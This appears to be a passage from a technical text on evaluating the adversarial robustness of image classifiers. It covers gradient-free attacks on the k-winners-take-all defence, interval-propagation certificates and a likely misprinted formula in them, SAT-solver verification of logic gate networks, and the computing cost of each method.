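The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to make its gradients useless. Each layer passes on only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose that $k = 1$ and a layer's two values are 1.000 and 0.999. The layer outputs (1.000, 0). If a tiny change to the image lowers the first value by 0.002, the output becomes (0, 0.999), and the next layer receives a completely different pattern. The derivative is correct while the first value is larger, but it contains no information about the switch. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer passes on a tenth of its values, so such switches happen constantly. They plotted the true class's lead along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range.

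The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a normally trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their gradient attacks took at most 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

They therefore looked for a direction that would be useful over a larger region. Let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. The loss averaged over this noise is smooth even if the loss itself has jumps, and outputs alone are enough to estimate its gradient:

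$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[J(x + \xi)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}[J(x + \xi)\, \xi] \approx \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[J(x + \xi_j) - J(x - \xi_j)\right] \xi_j$$

The first step works because the derivative can act on the smooth density of the noise instead of on $J$. This applies the earlier noise-averaging argument to the whole network at once. It doesn't use the chain rule, so it avoids the errors of a layer-by-layer pseudogradient, but it needs many more runs of the network. Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255 and used 20,000 perturbations for each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Ordinary adversarial training keeps about 47% accuracy at this ε, so the new activation made the adversarially trained network much less robust.

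The published description of this attack is inconsistent. In the text, the attack estimates gradients from finite differences, as above, but the printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the nearby points. The two methods agree for a smooth loss but not for one with jumps, because averaging gradients leaves the jumps out. On the staircase classifier, for example, the average gradient is still zero. The result holds either way, since anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network.

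The designers had tested their defence with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy and called this the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Uesato and colleagues found an extreme case in which a denoising defence had 75% accuracy against examples made on the undefended classifier but 0% when they ran PGD on the whole system.

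Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, but no single strategy worked on every one. They concluded that people must adapt attacks to each defence and cannot automate this work. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it have since weakened the claim about automation.

### What outputs alone cannot show

Like a failed gradient-based attack, a failed gradient-free attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. *Square Attack* includes a convergence theorem, but it applies only to a variant of the attack, with a smooth loss and no limit on the size of the changes. Even then, it guarantees only that the search finds a point where the gradient is close to zero. If the loss is shaped like a staircase, every point except the jumps meets that condition.

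Logic-like networks can hide adversarial examples from these attacks too. Suppose twenty inputs to an And unit share the largest weighted distance from their centres and have equal scales. An attacker can raise the unit's output only by moving all twenty closer to their centres at once. A random SPSA direction almost always moves some closer and others further away, and so does its opposite, so the largest distance is the same at both points and the estimated slope is zero. Only about one direction in 500,000 moves all twenty the same way relative to their centres, so even a step with 8,192 directions would usually estimate a slope of zero for this unit. Square Attack has a similar problem, because a square that leaves out any of the twenty can't raise the output, and the attack keeps only changes that reduce the lead.

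De Alfaro's pseudogradient moves all twenty inputs closer in a single step. Attacks based on outputs therefore can't replace pseudogradients on such networks, and a careful evaluator would run both. The problem may be less severe in a real network than in this example, because other units may respond to smaller changes.

### Interval propagation

A proof has to cover every permitted image. Interval propagation does this by computing, for each unit, a range that is certain to contain its output. It starts with the pixel ranges that ε allows, and each layer turns its input ranges into output ranges. If the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no change within ε can alter the answer.

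For a weighted sum, the range extends $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ on either side of the current value. For a single unit the range is exact, because an attacker can reach both ends. Over several layers it becomes too wide, because the method ignores how the units' outputs depend on each other. Suppose one unit outputs $x$ and another outputs $1 - x$, with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum is always 1, but interval propagation gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. The method may therefore fail to certify a robust image.

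An MWD unit gives each input a score, $s_i(t) = e^{-(u_i(t - w_i))^2}$, and outputs the lowest score. If input $i$ can take any value from $l_i$ to $r_i$, its score is lowest at whichever end is further from the centre, $w_i$. Its score is highest at $c_i$, the permitted value nearest $w_i$, and equals 1 there if $w_i$ itself is permitted.

The unit's output is lowest when the input with the lowest possible score takes that score. It is highest when every input has its highest score, and even then the unit outputs the lowest of these. Both ends of the range are therefore minima over the inputs:

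$$L = \min_i \min\{s_i(l_i),\, s_i(r_i)\}, \qquad R = \min_i s_i(c_i)$$

For a negated unit, the range runs from $1 - R$ to $1 - L$.

The three-input unit from the earlier attack example shows how this works. Its centres are 0, its scales are 3 and ε is 0.3:

| Input | Permitted values | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.698 |
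| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.237 | 1 |

The minimums of the last two columns give a range from 0.0007 to 0.445. The pseudogradient attack reached an output of exactly 0.445, the upper end.

### The MWD certificate and its misprint

Agrawal and colleagues report that interval propagation certifies more than 83% accuracy for their MWD networks on MNIST at ε = 0.2. However, the formula in their technical report takes the maximum over the inputs to compute both ends of the output range. In the example above, this gives a range from 0.237 to 1. The unit's output for the unaltered image is 0.039, which falls outside that range, so a certificate based on the formula would be worthless.

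The printed formula almost certainly did not produce the 83%. Training allowed scales as low as 0.01, and an input with that scale has a score of at least 0.9999 whatever its value. Under the printed formula, one such input gives the unit a range from 0.9999 to 1 for every image. Nearly every first-layer unit probably has one among its 784 inputs. The later layers would then receive almost the same ranges for every image, so the method could certify images from only one class, at most about 11% of the MNIST test images.

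This makes a misprint likely, but doesn't prove that the code used the correct formula. The reported bounds are at least consistent, since the certified accuracy is slightly below the accuracy under the best attack for ε up to 0.2. Until somebody checks the formula in the code, the 83% is better treated as a reported figure than as an established lower bound. Repeating the calculation with the minima would settle the matter and take little computation.

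A certificate at ε = 0.2 is plausible even though de Alfaro's sensitivity bound stopped being useful at about 0.011. His bound assumes that every unit is at its steepest point, while interval propagation uses the actual image. For a white pixel, with a centre of 0 and a scale of 3, the sensitivity bound allows the pixel's score to change by up to 0.51 at ε = 0.2, but the score stays between 0.0001 and 0.003. The flat regions that deprive an attacker of a gradient also keep the ranges narrow.

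Agrawal and colleagues also found that, for ε from 0.05 to 0.25, their certified accuracy exceeded the accuracy of adversarially trained ReLU networks under I-FGSM. That comparison depends on how well they trained the ReLU networks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 88.25% accuracy at ε = 0.3 after 50 runs of Square Attack per image, and 88.13% under the best white-box attack then known. These figures are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, but they suggest that good adversarial training can exceed 83% at ε = 0.2.

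### Checking a logic circuit with a solver

Discrete logic has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but it suits a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. If the conditions describe a successful attack, any values the solver finds give an adversarial example, while a proof that none exist shows that no input the conditions allow can succeed.

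The staircase classifiers show why this can be easy. We can describe the input with one bit for each stair, where bit 5 is on if $x$ is at least 0.5, bit 6 is on if $x$ is at least 0.6, and so on. For $x = 0.48$ and ε = 0.05, bits 1 to 4 must be on and bits 6 to 9 must be off, so only bit 5 can change. The fragile classifier outputs "bright" if bit 5 is on, so the solver finds an adversarial example by switching it on. The robust classifier outputs "bright" only if bit 6 is on, which is impossible here, so no adversarial example exists. FGSM had failed on both classifiers in the same way.

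Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, apply this method to trained logic gate networks. Each gate becomes a few short conditions. An And gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ needs three:

$$(\lnot c \lor a) \land (\lnot c \lor b) \land (c \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b)$$

The network predicts the class with the most output bits on, so the solver also has to compare counts. Kresse and colleagues add a small circuit that sorts each class's bits so that those that are on come first. The fifth sorted bit is then on exactly when at least five bits were on.

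Their definition of robustness covers all inputs. The solver receives two copies of the network and looks for two similar inputs that get different answers, at least one with confidence above a threshold κ. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the output bits that are on. Two inputs are similar if each numerical feature differs by at most a set number of levels and all other features match. Repeated queries with different thresholds find the lowest κ at which no such pair exists. Unlike certified accuracy, the result covers inputs outside the test set, but it guarantees nothing about answers whose confidence is not above that κ.

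The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified tabular personal data, such as credit records. Kresse and colleagues also used the same encoding to test fairness, checking whether changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, could change a confident answer. For two example networks, one with 300 gates per layer, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. The search for the lowest threshold succeeded within the eight-hour limit for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the German Credit dataset. A robustness query can take longer because the numerical features may vary too.

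German Credit had the most features of the five datasets, 16 compared with 7 to 9 in the others, so difficulty depends on more than the number of gates. Each extra bit that can vary doubles the number of possible inputs, although a good solver rules out most of them in large groups. Proving robustness around one image is usually easier, because it needs only one copy of the network and many of the input bits are fixed. For example, if an MNIST network first rounds each pixel at 0.5, a change of 0.3 can affect only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels fall outside that range.

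SAT solvers can also verify binarized networks, as Kresse and colleagues point out, but a binarized unit is much more complicated than a logic gate. A gate has two inputs, while a binarized unit may have to count how many of its 784 inputs match its weights. Adding up 784 bits takes roughly 4,000 two-input gates, several times as many as in the largest network Kresse and colleagues verified. Integer programs avoid this expansion because they handle sums directly. In the combinatorial attacks of Khalil and colleagues, a completed search that finds no adversarial example proves that none exists within ε. Their run times can't be compared directly with those for logic gate networks, because each of their searches concerned one image at a small ε, while each query by Kresse and colleagues concerned every pair of similar inputs.

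### What each kind of evidence costs

The table gives the amount of work in one setup for each method. The figures for SPSA and Square Attack are the most that the setup allowed, and other tests in the same studies allowed more:

| Method | Amount of work | Network |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 8,192 directions, 100 steps | 1.6 million runs per image | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers |
| Square Attack | 10,000 runs per image | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
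| Averaging over noise | 2 million evaluations per image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| Interval propagation | 2 to 3 times the work of one run per image | 1,546 MWD units, MNIST |
| Integer program | 27 to 777 seconds per image | 200 to 400 binarized hidden units |
| SAT solver | seconds to more than 8 hours for all inputs | 150 to 900 logic gates |

Attacks that use only a network's outputs work on networks of any size, but they take longer when each run of the network is slower. They often finish early. SPSA brought an undefended CIFAR-10 network below 5% accuracy after only 2,048 runs per image. Slow defences are much harder to test, so Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend on only 100 images. They also point out that attacks without gradients are far too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every step. The designer of a network with no usable gradient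 or pseudogradient therefore can't use adversarial training, the most reliable known way to make a network more robust.

Interval propagation is fast enough for large networks, but its ranges widen from layer to layer until they no longer separate the classes. How soon this happens depends on the network's size, type of unit and training. The MWD result comes from four fully connected layers, so it provides little evidence about deeper networks or photographs.

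Exact solvers lose no precision, but they can run out of time on large networks. The integer program mostly failed to finish on binarized networks with more than 200 units per layer. The largest logic gate network in the SAT experiments had 900 gates, compared with 8,000 in the smallest accurate MNIST circuit described earlier and 61 million in the best CIFAR-10 circuit. The solvers' limits also depend on ε and the number of free input bits, so a much larger circuit might still be manageable for individual images. An evaluator can save most of the solver's time by running the attacks and interval propagation first and giving the solver only the images they leave undecided.
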